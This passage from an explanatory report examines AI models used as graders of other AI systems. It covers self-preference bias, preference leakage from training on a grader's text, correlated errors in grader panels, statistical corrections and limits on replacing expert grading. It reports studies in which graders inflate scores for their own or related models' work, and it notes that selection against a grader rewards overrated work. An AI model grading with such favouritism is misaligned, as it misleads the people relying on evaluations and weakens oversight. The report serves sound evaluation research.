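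Model graders are also better at comparing AI systems than at grading single deliverables, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many tasks. In one study in Nagl's survey, a model ranked ten systems that wrote German court press releases, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the experts' ranking. Patel and colleagues had models from three companies grade the same answers from three AI systems. All three graders ranked the systems in the same order overall, but their rankings were identical on only 35% of individual questions. The study compared the graders with each other, not with experts, so the overall order could still reflect a bias that all three share.

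A model grader can also help find an expert's mistakes. In a study of final exams at US law schools, researchers reviewed the exams on which the professor's and the model's grades differed most, and found errors by both. The Cambridge-led team recommends using AI this way, to flag large differences for a person to check. This saves little time, since an expert still has to grade every piece of work, but it helps people recheck the grades most likely to be wrong.

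## Experiments on whether model graders favour their own kind

Researchers call it self-preference when a model grader scores its own output, or that of related models, higher than the quality warrants. A grader that is lenient only in these cases can produce a wrong ranking even if its average agreement with experts looks good.

It is hard to know how often a model grader should prefer its own work. Suppose a grader compares 100 of its own legal memos with another model's and prefers its own in 70 pairs. If experts would also prefer its memos in 70 pairs, the total gives no sign of bias, but if they would prefer them in only 50, the grader has inflated its own win rate by 20 percentage points.

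Even a correct total can hide bias. Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which the grader's own memo really is better, $m$ the share of those pairs in which it picks its own, and $u$ the share of the other pairs in which it wrongly picks its own. Then

$$\text{inflation of the win rate} = (1-q)\,u - q\,(1-m).$$

Suppose the grader's memo is better in 70 of 100 pairs. The grader picks its own memo in 60 of those pairs, and also in 10 of the 30 pairs where its memo is worse. The 10 undeserved wins offset the 10 missed ones, so its win rate is the correct 70%, even though it wrongly picked its own memo in a third of the pairs it should have lost. Most of the later experiments therefore concentrate on $u$, the pairs that the grader's own work should lose.

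Much of this research goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. They had models judge news summaries, and found that the better a model was at picking out its own writing, the more it favoured that writing. This suggested that models might favour their own work because they recognise it. But a news summary has no single right answer, so it was hard to tell how much a model preferred its own summaries because they were actually better.

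### Questions with answers that software can check

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by using 500 maths problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programming tasks, whose answers software can check. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from very small ones to GPT-4o. Each grader judged every pair in both orders, and if it picked a different winner the second time, the researchers recorded a tie.

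Models that solved more problems were also better graders, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 depending on the task. They also preferred their own answers more often, and these preferences were mostly justified. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model, was right 97% of the time when it preferred its own.

That 97% is weak evidence about fairness, though. If a strong model's answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 such pairs, the model would be right 95% of the time by always picking its own answer. A better test is the pairs in which the grader's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 86% of those pairs on maths and 73% on knowledge questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they did answer wrongly, they were generally more likely to prefer their own answer to the correct one.

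A model can favour its own answers without knowing who wrote them. If it misreads a problem and gets 12 instead of 15, it may well misread the problem again when grading. The answer 12 will then look right, whichever model wrote it.

### Comparing a model's mistakes with other models' mistakes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, who also set out the formula above, tested that explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). They first had a grader compare its own wrong answer with a better one. Then they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the grader gives its own wrong answer a 50% chance of winning and the other model's a 45% chance, only the 5-point difference is evidence of self-preference. The other 45 points show that the grader is bad at judging this question.

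The team re-ran four earlier studies with this control, including those by Panickssery and by Chen, using 16 models and 37,448 pairs of answers. For open-ended tasks, models not being tested decided which answer was worse. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

The result was reversed on the news summaries. For one set, GPT-4 gave its own worse summaries a 49% chance of winning, compared with about 67% for other models' worse summaries. That comparison covers only 59 summaries and relies on GPT-5 to judge which were worse, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 was biased against itself, though it does undermine the claim that GPT-4 favoured itself.

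The 89.6% average hides an important difference between weak and strong graders. These are the results for one family of models on everyday chat requests:

| Qwen2.5 model (parameters) | Chance given to its own worse answers | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
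| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest models graded at close to chance, whoever had written the answers. They were the least accurate graders in the family, and without the control this makes them look like the most biased. The 32-billion-parameter model made far fewer mistakes, but self-preference accounted for more than half of its error on its own answers.

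People choose strong models as graders, so an average that includes many weak ones understates the problem. Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 20 points on maths and 19 on knowledge questions, though these figures are based on only 20 maths problems and 50 knowledge questions. Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23 points on knowledge questions but none on maths, so testing a grader on one subject can't establish that it is fair on others.

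The control seems mostly sound. The results were similar when the researchers used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the grader, so the answers differed in little but wording. However, the control could miss a grader's preference for models from its own family. If a substitute came from that family and the grader favoured it too, the subtraction would remove part of the bias that matters for a ranking.

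### Pairs of equally good answers

For work that software can't check, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of equally good answers in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Across such pairs, a fair grader should not favour its own answers overall. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each one out of 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other.

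Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs. As a baseline, the researchers gave it pairs written by other models and designated one answer in each pair in advance. It chose that answer both times in 43.4% of pairs, so they put its bias at 30.7 percentage points.

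At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs, 22.9 points below its baseline. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. The average bias across all 20 was less than 2 points in the models' own favour, but the typical model had a bias of about 12 points in one direction or the other.

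Subtracting the baseline does not remove a grader's general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The baseline counts each pair of other models' answers from both sides, so a grader whose verdicts were always consistent would get 50% whatever kind of answer it preferred. The baseline therefore measures how consistent the grader's verdicts are. If LongCat writes long answers and prefers long answers from anyone, it will look self-preferring, and Claude might look self-critical because it prefers longer answers than it writes. A better baseline would use other models' answers that resemble the grader's own in length and style.

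"Equal quality" is also approximate. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the permitted gap. The team had three experts sort 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, and the experts' groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs. That level of agreement is reasonable because the team deliberately chose close cases, but it means that one answer was better in some of the supposedly equal pairs.

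### Self-preference in rubric grading

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used 12 models to test for self-preference in rubric grading, which might leave less room for it because the grader doesn't have to choose between its own work and a rival's. They started with criteria that software can check, such as an instruction to use no commas. For each grader, they divided the false-pass rate on its own work by the rate on unrelated models' work, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

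On instructions of this kind, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47. Eleven of the 12 were above 1, but only two were statistically significantly so. One of those two was Qwen3-235B's ratio of 1.30. At that ratio, if the model wrongly passed 10% of other models' failures, it would wrongly pass 13% of its own.

In an experiment with computer code, each criterion was whether a program would pass a particular test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly mark a failure as a pass when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. The ratio can be that high only because GPT-5 made this mistake with at most 5% of the unrelated models' failures, since it can't have made it with more than 100% of its own.

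GPT-5 is a strong programmer, so its failures may also be harder to spot than other models' failures. To check, Pombal and colleagues grouped the cases by how accurately all 12 graders had judged them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and they conclude that its self-preference is real. This isn't quite conclusive, because the groups reflect how hard a case was for graders in general. GPT-5 presumably missed the errors when it submitted the code, so it is likely to miss them again when grading. A stricter test would compare GPT-5's failures with other models' failures on the same problems, as Roytburg's team did.

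Self-preference had a small effect on overall scores for most models. Pombal and colleagues had 12 models grade 5,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, and used the majority verdict of five models as a reference. After allowing for how strict each grader was overall, they found that GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored itself 10.9 points too high. The median for all 12 was about half a point too high, and five models scored themselves too low.

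Some of GPT-5's 4.6 points may not be self-preference, since the two Claude graders also scored it above the reference, by 1.0 and 1.9 points. But even a 3-point bonus could change a ranking, because the top two systems on MKA are 1.4 points apart.

Self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe a fault, where a response that meets the criterion loses points, and on subjects such as communication and when to send a patient to emergency care. Among the models tested with several grading formats, it was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than with rubrics, so GDPval is probably more exposed to it than MKA.

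### How large the bias is, and where the studies disagree

Most of the self-preference found in the early studies disappears after controlling for quality, but some strong graders still show a bias of 10 to 20 points on comparisons they should lose. The effect on a win rate is smaller. If a model should lose half of its comparisons, a 12-point bias on those adds 6 points to its win rate. In rubric scores, the bias is usually a point or two and occasionally more.

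The studies disagree about whether stronger models are more biased. Chen's and Roytburg's teams both found more self-preference in larger models, but Yang's team found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. Bias differed by 20 points between two versions of the same model, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of the disagreement may come from comparing models from different companies with different training methods, which could hide an effect of size within each family. A grader's general ability and an earlier version's results are therefore no substitute for testing the grader itself.

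Findings also differ on whether having the grader reason before giving a verdict reduces this bias. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning made graders substantially less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent benefits, and the Qwen models often became more biased. Yang's team saw slightly more bias in some graders that explained themselves first, and Pombal's team found that extra reasoning effort did not reduce bias on checkable instructions. These results are compatible if reasoning mainly makes graders more accurate. A more accurate grader will choose its own wrong answers less often, but it will also choose other models' wrong answers less often, so the difference between the two won't necessarily shrink.

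Why models favour their own output is the least settled question. Panickssery's team and Pombal and colleagues both found that models better at recognising their own output favour it more, but this correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the bias. A model with a distinctive style could recognise its work by that style and also prefer the style in anyone's work. Roytburg and colleagues found that graders were about as uncertain when judging their own answers to hard questions as when judging other models' answers, which suggests that recognising an answer as their own did not make them more confident.

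### Models trained on the grader's own text

A grader can also favour a model that another company built. Developers often train new models on text written by existing ones, because it is much cheaper than text written by people. The new model picks up some of the older one's phrasing, formatting and ways of arguing. If the older model later grades the new one's work, it may give higher scores for these similarities even when they don't make the work better.

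Li, Sun and colleagues showed that AI graders can favour models trained on data generated by the grader itself or by a closely related model. They call this preference leakage, in a paper of that name for the ICLR 2026 conference.

One way to detect the effect is to train two copies of the same small model, one on text from grader A and the other on text from grader B, and have both graders compare the two copies. If A prefers the copy trained on A's text and B prefers the copy trained on B's text, they can't both be right about which copy is better.

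Preference leakage makes it harder to find an independent grader, because a buyer can tell from company names which models share a developer, but not whose text they were trained on. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some degree, through this kind of training or through similar data, and say there is no settled way to define or measure how related they are. They calculate their own ratios as if models from different companies were unrelated. If a grader is also lenient with models trained on its text, the comparison group is not neutral and the ratio will be too low.

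### Disguising who wrote the work

If recognition causes self-preference, disguising who wrote an answer should remove it. In 2025, Mahbub and Feng tested this with reading comprehension questions. Replacing a few words in the answers with synonyms reduced self-preference. But when they went further and made the two answers more alike in style, self-preference came back.

One reason may be that an answer is recognisable by more than its wording. Its choice of option, selection of evidence and order of argument can all survive a paraphrase. A grader that wrongly chose option B when it answered the question will probably still favour answers that choose B, however they are worded. Paraphrasing can't correct that mistake, because the grader would make it whoever wrote the answer.

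Roytburg and colleagues' re-run of the experiment supports this explanation for two of the three graders they tested. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave their own wrong answers a 30% to 34% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers a higher chance, so they showed no self-preference that a disguise could remove. Only Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers, by 6.5 points.

Authorship is even harder to disguise in professional deliverables. A grader may recognise a workbook's author from the layout, the choice of charts or the way the formulas are built, and changing any of these could make the workbook better or worse.

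Another approach is to change the question graders are asked instead of the answers they grade. Yang and colleagues had graders choose the better of two answers on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias of four strongly biased models by 31.5% on average, but most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%.

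### Evidence from professional work

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier and mostly short questions. The evidence from professional deliverables is more relevant but less well controlled.

GDPval's grader, an OpenAI model, agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Self-preference could explain this, but so could a bias against OpenAI's models, since either would lower agreement. The work of strong models may also be harder to tell apart from a professional's. Comparing the win rates that the grader and the experts gave each model would show whether the grader was too generous or too harsh.

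Hong, at Epoch AI, found in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is the most direct evidence from current models, but it doesn't show whether they favour their own work or AI work in general. It would help to have each model compare the same human work with another model's version. If a grader favoured the other model's version just as much, it would have a bias against human work rather than for its own.

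A preference for AI work in general would make AI look closer to professional quality than it is, but it wouldn't necessarily change the ranking of the AI systems. A preference for the grader's own work would also distort the ranking.

Google DeepMind chose an OpenAI model to grade MKA so that the grader would not favour Google's Gemini models. Singh and colleagues also report seeing no sign that the grader favoured OpenAI's models, since GPT-6 Astra came last of the four systems. But coming last doesn't rule out favouritism. If the grader's bias accounted for 4 points of GPT-6 Astra's 69.3%, about as much as GPT-5 added to its own score on HealthBench, the true score would be about 65% and GPT-6 Astra would still be last.

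The MKA team could test whether the grader favours OpenAI's models by using the 50 deliverables that experts also graded and comparing its false-pass rate on work by OpenAI's models with its rate on work by other companies' models. The sample is small and spread over several models, so this test would probably detect only a large bias. Having a second grader from a third company grade all 200 tasks would be more informative, because if the first grader favours OpenAI, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the other models should change under the second.

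### Graders from other companies and panels of graders

The simplest remedy is to use a grader from another company, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. This works best when only one company's models are being compared. In a ranking of all the leading models, any strong grader is likely to be related to some of the models it grades. For example, a grader chosen to be independent of Google's models may be related to OpenAI's.

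Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of five models from different families by majority vote. On the checkable instructions, the panel was at least as accurate as its individual members and showed less self-preference, though still some.

A panel helps because a majority vote limits the influence of one biased grader. Suppose one of five graders always passes its own failing work, while each of the other four wrongly passes 10% of that work, independently of the others. The biased grader can change the panel's verdict only when the other four split evenly, which happens about 5% of the time. Real graders often make the same mistakes, so an actual panel would do worse.

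Pombal and colleagues found that including accurate graders mattered more than including graders from many model families. They also reduced self-preference by dropping criteria on which the graders often disagreed. On professional work, dropping those criteria could do more harm than good, because they may be the ones that require the most judgement.

Panels also multiply the cost of grading, but controlling the bias need not be expensive. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark with rubrics for professional work, describes model graders designed to reduce self-preference while cutting the cost of evaluation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A cheap grader makes it more practical to have experts check a sample of verdicts for each company's models separately. This would reveal any bonus a grader gives its own company's models, which an overall agreement rate can hide.

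## What mathematics says about grading AI with AI

If experts check a sample of a model grader's verdicts, simple arithmetic can remove the average effect of the grader's errors from a system's score. Similar arithmetic shows that a model grader can save only a limited amount of expert work, and why adding more model graders does little to replace the experts.

### Correcting a biased grader

In the study by Singh and colleagues, MKA's grader had a false-pass rate of 7.1% and a false-fail rate of 2.1%. Suppose an AI system's work meets half of its criteria. The grader will pass 97.9% of that half and 7.1% of the other half, so the measured pass rate will be 52.5%.

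If $t$ is the true pass rate, $m$ the rate the grader reports, $a$ its false-pass rate and $b$ its false-fail rate, then

$$m = t(1-b) + (1-t)a.$$

Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve this for the true pass rate:

$$t = \frac{m-a}{1-a-b} = \frac{0.525-0.071}{1-0.071-0.021} = 0.50.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

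The distortion varies with the quality of the work. At these error rates, a system that meets 20% of its criteria would score about 25%, while one that meets 77% would get the right score because the false passes and false fails cancel out. The grader shrinks the gaps between systems' scores by about 9% but keeps the systems in the right order.

A corrected figure is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. The false-pass rate of MKA's grader is uncertain (3.6% to 11.4%), so the corrected figure of 50% could be anywhere from 47.5% to 51.9%. That range is about as wide as the error being corrected, and wider than the gap between the top two systems on MKA.

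The ranking is reliable only if the grader has the same error rates on everyone's work. Suppose its false-pass rate doubles to 14.2% for models from its own family, a form of self-preference. Work from that family that meets half of its criteria now scores 56%. The general correction lowers this to 53.9%, which is still 3.9 points too high. It also increases the family's undeserved lead over an equally good rival from about 3.5 points to 3.9, because dividing by $1-a-b$ widens every gap, including one caused by favouritism. Using the family's own false-pass rate would give the correct 50%, but experts would have to grade some of the family's work to find that rate.

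The errors are much larger with a poor grader. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two AI models grade Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to multiple-choice biology questions. The questions have known answers, so Fiedler could check every estimate. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The uncorrected verdicts put it about 12 points behind, and applying a single correction to both models put it 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the grader. The confidence intervals excluded the true difference by a wide margin.

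The quantity $1-a-b$ is 0.91 for MKA's grader, but it was only 0.09 and 0.18 for these graders on Gemma's answers, which means they barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends publishing this quantity separately for each model being compared, and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

### Using a few expert grades to correct many model grades

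Prediction-powered inference is a way to correct a score without working out the two error rates. Experts grade a random sample of one system's work, and the model grader grades both that sample and everything else. The average difference between the expert grades $H$ and the model grades $M$ on the sample then corrects the average model grade on the rest:

$$\hat t = \text{average } M \text{ on the rest} + \text{average } (H-M) \text{ on the sample}.$$

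Suppose the model grader passes 56% of 10,000 criteria. On another 400, chosen at random, it passes 228 (57%) and the experts pass 204 (51%). The grader's pass rate on the sample is 6 points too high, so the corrected score is 56% − 6% = 50%.

The experts' 400 verdicts would give an estimate on their own, but with a margin of error of about 5 points, since the sample might happen to contain unusually easy criteria. Comparing experts and grader on the same criteria removes most of that luck. If the grader's error rates are 14.2% and 2.1%, as in the favouritism example, the margin falls to about 3 points. Experts working alone would have to grade about 1,100 criteria to do as well. (This treats verdicts as independent; criteria from the same deliverable are not, so the real margins would be wider.)

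*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that with large samples this method gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction. A refinement, PPI++, gives the model grades less weight when they are less informative, so a useless grader does not make the estimate worse. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

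Both methods correct a system's average grade but not its individual grades. They can show that a grader passed 6% too many criteria, but not which ones, so they don't help anyone who has to accept or reject a particular report or who wants to choose the highest-graded output.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that a grader's ordinary pairwise comparisons can't reveal a bias such as a preference for elaborate answers, so they can't be used to avoid the cost of experts. Suppose a grader picks an elaborate report over a plain one 73% of the time. The elaborate report may be better, or the two may be equally good and the grader may like elaboration. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, whichever other reports these two are compared with. On 48 sets of real comparisons, collecting 26 times as many verdicts gave no information about which explanation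 was true.

There are two ways to measure an AI grader's bias. Experts can grade a few of the items, or the evaluator can show the grader a plain and an elaborate version of the same content. Any preference between the two versions must then be bias. Xu and colleagues tested 15 AI graders and found that correcting for elaboration helped five cheap ones considerably but made no difference to the strongest.

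### Why a grader may only halve the expert work

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that any such correction can save. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the expert and model verdicts on the work of the system being evaluated. However many model grades are available, each expert grade can then do the work of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

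expert grades. They also proved that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the grader agrees with experts on no more of the work than the system gets right. Each expert grade is then worth at most two, so a grader that is no more accurate than the system it grades can at best halve the number of expert grades needed.

For example, suppose 90 of a system's 100 deliverables are good and the grader agrees with experts on 90. A grader that passed everything would agree just as often but provide no information. In the best case, the grader catches all ten bad deliverables but wrongly fails ten good ones. Half of its fail verdicts are then wrong, but its verdicts combined with 100 expert grades give an estimate of the share of good deliverables as precise as 180 expert grades alone would give. If it instead passes five bad deliverables and fails five good ones, the combined estimate is only as precise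 as one from about 125 expert grades.

High agreement with experts therefore doesn't guarantee a large saving. Using the error rates of MKA's grader, the formula gives:

| System's true pass rate | Grader's agreement with experts | Most that 100 expert grades can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 580 |
| 90% | 97% | 400 |
| 95% | 98% | 270 |
| 99% | 98% | 140 |

The grader is the same in every row. As the system improves, agreement rises slightly but the saving falls by three-quarters, because the system's few real failures become hard to distinguish from the grader's false alarms.

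A grader's agreement with experts is also a poor guide to whether it ranks systems correctly. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader that agrees with experts on a share $r$ of each system's work can be relied on to order two systems only when their true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. For MKA's 96.2% agreement, that threshold is 7.6 points, but all four systems on MKA are within 4 points of one another. The threshold assumes the worst case, in which all the grader's errors help one system and hurt the other.

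The proof of the factor of two assumes that verdicts are pass or fail, that experts define the truth and grade a random sample, and that the method is right on average whatever the grader's bias. It also assumes that the grader agrees with experts at least half the time. The most important assumption is that grading a task is about as hard as doing it, because otherwise comparing the grader's agreement rate with the system's score would not make sense. If the grader makes only half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four.

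In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two, except when the best models of the time graded a much weaker one. It was often well below two on the multiple-choice questions. Letting the grader express uncertainty instead of only pass or fail increased the saving, but it was still below two for the strongest systems.

Some methods try to do better by using extra information. One divides the tasks into groups and samples each group separately, but Dorner and colleagues found that this rarely got past a factor of two for the strongest systems. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the grader's true- and false-pass rates into the estimate and lets them vary across kinds of output. If those rates are already known from earlier work, experts have less to grade. But this assumes that the rates stay the same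 for a new system, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test.

### What a panel of graders is worth

If expert grades are scarce, a panel of AI graders might seem a good alternative. Its value depends on how often the graders make the same mistakes. Let $r$ be the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one grader's mistakes are unrelated to another's and 1 if they always make the same ones. When $k$ graders' verdicts are averaged, the random error is as large as it would be with

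$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent graders. Five graders with an error correlation of 0.6 are worth 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more hardly helps, because $n$ can never exceed $1/r$, which is 1.7 here.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The models judged how two short statements relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt on labelling products for online shops. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) is about forecasting, not grading, but it allows a comparison between copies of one model and different models.

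| Panel | Error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Forecasting: 10 copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Forecasting: 10 different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |

Choosing models from different families helps more than rewording the prompt. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, but no mixture of models came close to having independent errors.

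Kohli's full panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time; independent graders of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. On the other two sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel. *SynthAVE*'s panel did beat every member, so panels can help, but a buyer should compare a panel with its best member before paying for the rest. Human errors overlap too, but less than the models' do. By the same measure, Kohli put people at 4.0 to 5.8 votes, well above the models but short of nine.

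Two larger studies from 2025 measured the overlap in models' errors directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

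Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that stronger models make more similar mistakes. Nine AI graders gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

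Some of this overlap may just reflect hard questions, which most models get wrong for the same understandable reason. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-examined the evidence. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim's team. After the researchers adjusted for each question's difficulty, most of the overlap disappeared, and for some pairs of models it reversed. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a blind spot, the affected questions will look difficult, and the adjustment will remove the shared mistakes from the measured overlap.

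The reason graders make the same mistakes matters less to someone assembling a panel than to someone explaining why models are alike, because extra votes don't help with hard cases that all the graders get wrong. Difficulty would matter more if people found the same cases hard, because then experts might not help much either. Kohli tested this by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them. On the main set of questions, human disagreement explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall. These were short language puzzles, though, so the figures may not apply to financial models or legal memos.

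### Chains of graders

AI graders can also depend on one another in sequence, with each learning from the verdicts of the one before. Suppose experts supply pass/fail verdicts for the first grader, and every grader copies its teacher's verdicts but independently flips 5% of them. A flip usually turns a right verdict into a wrong one, but later flips sometimes repair earlier ones. After $n$ steps, agreement with the original experts is

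$$A_n = \frac{1 + 0.9^n}{2},$$

which is 95% after one step, about 80% after five and 67% after ten. Eventually it approaches 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Yet each grader still agrees with its own teacher 95% of the time, so somebody who checked only the latest step would see nothing wrong.

Fresh expert grades stop the decline. Suppose that at each step after the first, experts supply a random share of the verdicts the new grader learns from:

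| Graders in the chain | No fresh expert grades | 20% fresh | 50% fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 80% | 86% | 91% |
| 10 | 67% | 83% | 91% |

With 20% fresh grades, agreement levels off at about 82%, because the new expert verdicts restore as much agreement at each step as the flips remove.

This model overstates the harm from random errors. A real grader learns general patterns, and if 95% of the verdicts on a certain kind of report are right, it may well learn the usual verdict and ignore the exceptions. A mistake that follows a pattern is more dangerous, since the next grader can learn it as easily as it learns the experts' standards.

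Suppose 10% of the work consists of attractive reports with serious errors, and the first grader passes all of them but grades everything else correctly. If every later grader learns to make the same mistakes, agreement with experts stays at 90% throughout the chain. That is better than the 67% from random flips, but the graders also agree with each other 100% of the time, so comparing them, even the first with the tenth, doesn't reveal their mistakes.

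Mixing in fresh expert grades may not fix this either. If experts supply 20% of the training verdicts, 80% of the verdicts on attractive but faulty reports will still be "pass", and a grader that learns the more common verdict will keep passing them. The same expert grades would be more useful as a separate check. A random sample of 400 reports would include about 40 attractive but faulty ones, and the experts would reject some that the grader had passed. Developers could then retrain the grader on expert verdicts alone for that kind of report.

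Short chains of AI grading AI already exist. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests AI graders on 54 collections of code. People scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. All the AI models also came from one family, so if the labelling model and a grader shared a blind spot, the grader's resulting errors would count as correct.

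Some methods deliberately aim for agreement between graders. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted the ratings from ten AI graders to bring them closer to the group's consensus, without using human grades. On 100 open-ended requests, this raised the graders' average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81, presumably because many of their biases cancelled out. But the researchers warn that if most of the graders share a preference, such as for long answers, moving towards the consensus could reinforce it. They needed the human rankings to tell that the method had helped.

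### Whether judging is easier than producing

A common reply is that a grader doesn't need to be as capable as the system it grades, because judging work is easier than producing it. A planner might need all day to find a delivery schedule that satisfies 30 customers and 12 drivers, but only minutes to check a proposed one. Where this is true, the assumption behind the factor-of-two limit fails, and a weaker model can usefully grade a stronger one.

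Checking professional work is easier than producing it when the requirements can be stated in advance and the deliverable contains everything needed to check them. A grader can confirm that a budget adds up or that a quotation appears in the cited document without being able to produce the work itself. Rejecting work can be even easier, because one invented citation may be enough to fail a legal memo.

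Accepting the memo is harder. If it omits an important precedent, the grader has to know the law well enough to notice. Similarly, a company valuation can have correct formulas and an unrealistic growth forecast. To judge the forecast, the grader must form its own view of the company's prospects, which is most of the analyst's job.

When a grader has to solve the task itself, its own ability limits what it can recognise. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a grader can even reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a grader answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. System A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and system B gets the same 80 plus 15 more. If the grader marks every answer that differs from its own as wrong, it deducts 5 points from A and 15 from B, giving them 95% and 85%, when their true scores are 85% and 95%. Kim and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect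 with real models. When they used one model's answers as the answer key, it overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones.

A rubric that contains the answers, like MKA's, avoids this problem, but only because an expert has already solved the task. The expert's work can still be worthwhile, since the same rubric can be used to grade every system that attempts the task.

The formula from Dorner and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the difference this makes. At a true pass rate of 70%, close to the scores on MKA, 100 expert grades combined with MKA's grader could be as informative as about 600 expert grades alone. If the correlation between experts and GDPval's grader, which has no rubric, is close to the chance-corrected agreement of 0.30 estimated earlier, 100 expert grades combined with that grader would be as informative as only about 110. Replacing the grader with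 a second human expert, at a correlation of 0.40, would raise that to only about 120. When experts disagree this much, even a model grader as good as another expert would save very little expert time.

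## Experiments that train or select AI by a model's grades

An agreement study tests a grader on work that its grades did not influence. But a developer may also use the grades to keep only the highest-graded of several drafts, or to train an AI system to earn higher grades. Both processes favour good work, but they also favour work that the grader overrates. A grader that is accurate on ordinary deliverables can therefore misgrade those produced by selection or training.

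### Choosing the best-graded draft

Patwardhan and colleagues sampled four attempts at a GDPval task and had GPT-5 pick the best. A grader would pick the better of two drafts 75% of the time if each grade were the draft's true quality plus an unrelated error, with quality and error following bell curves of the same spread. That is about the same as the earlier estimate for GDPval's grader (74%).

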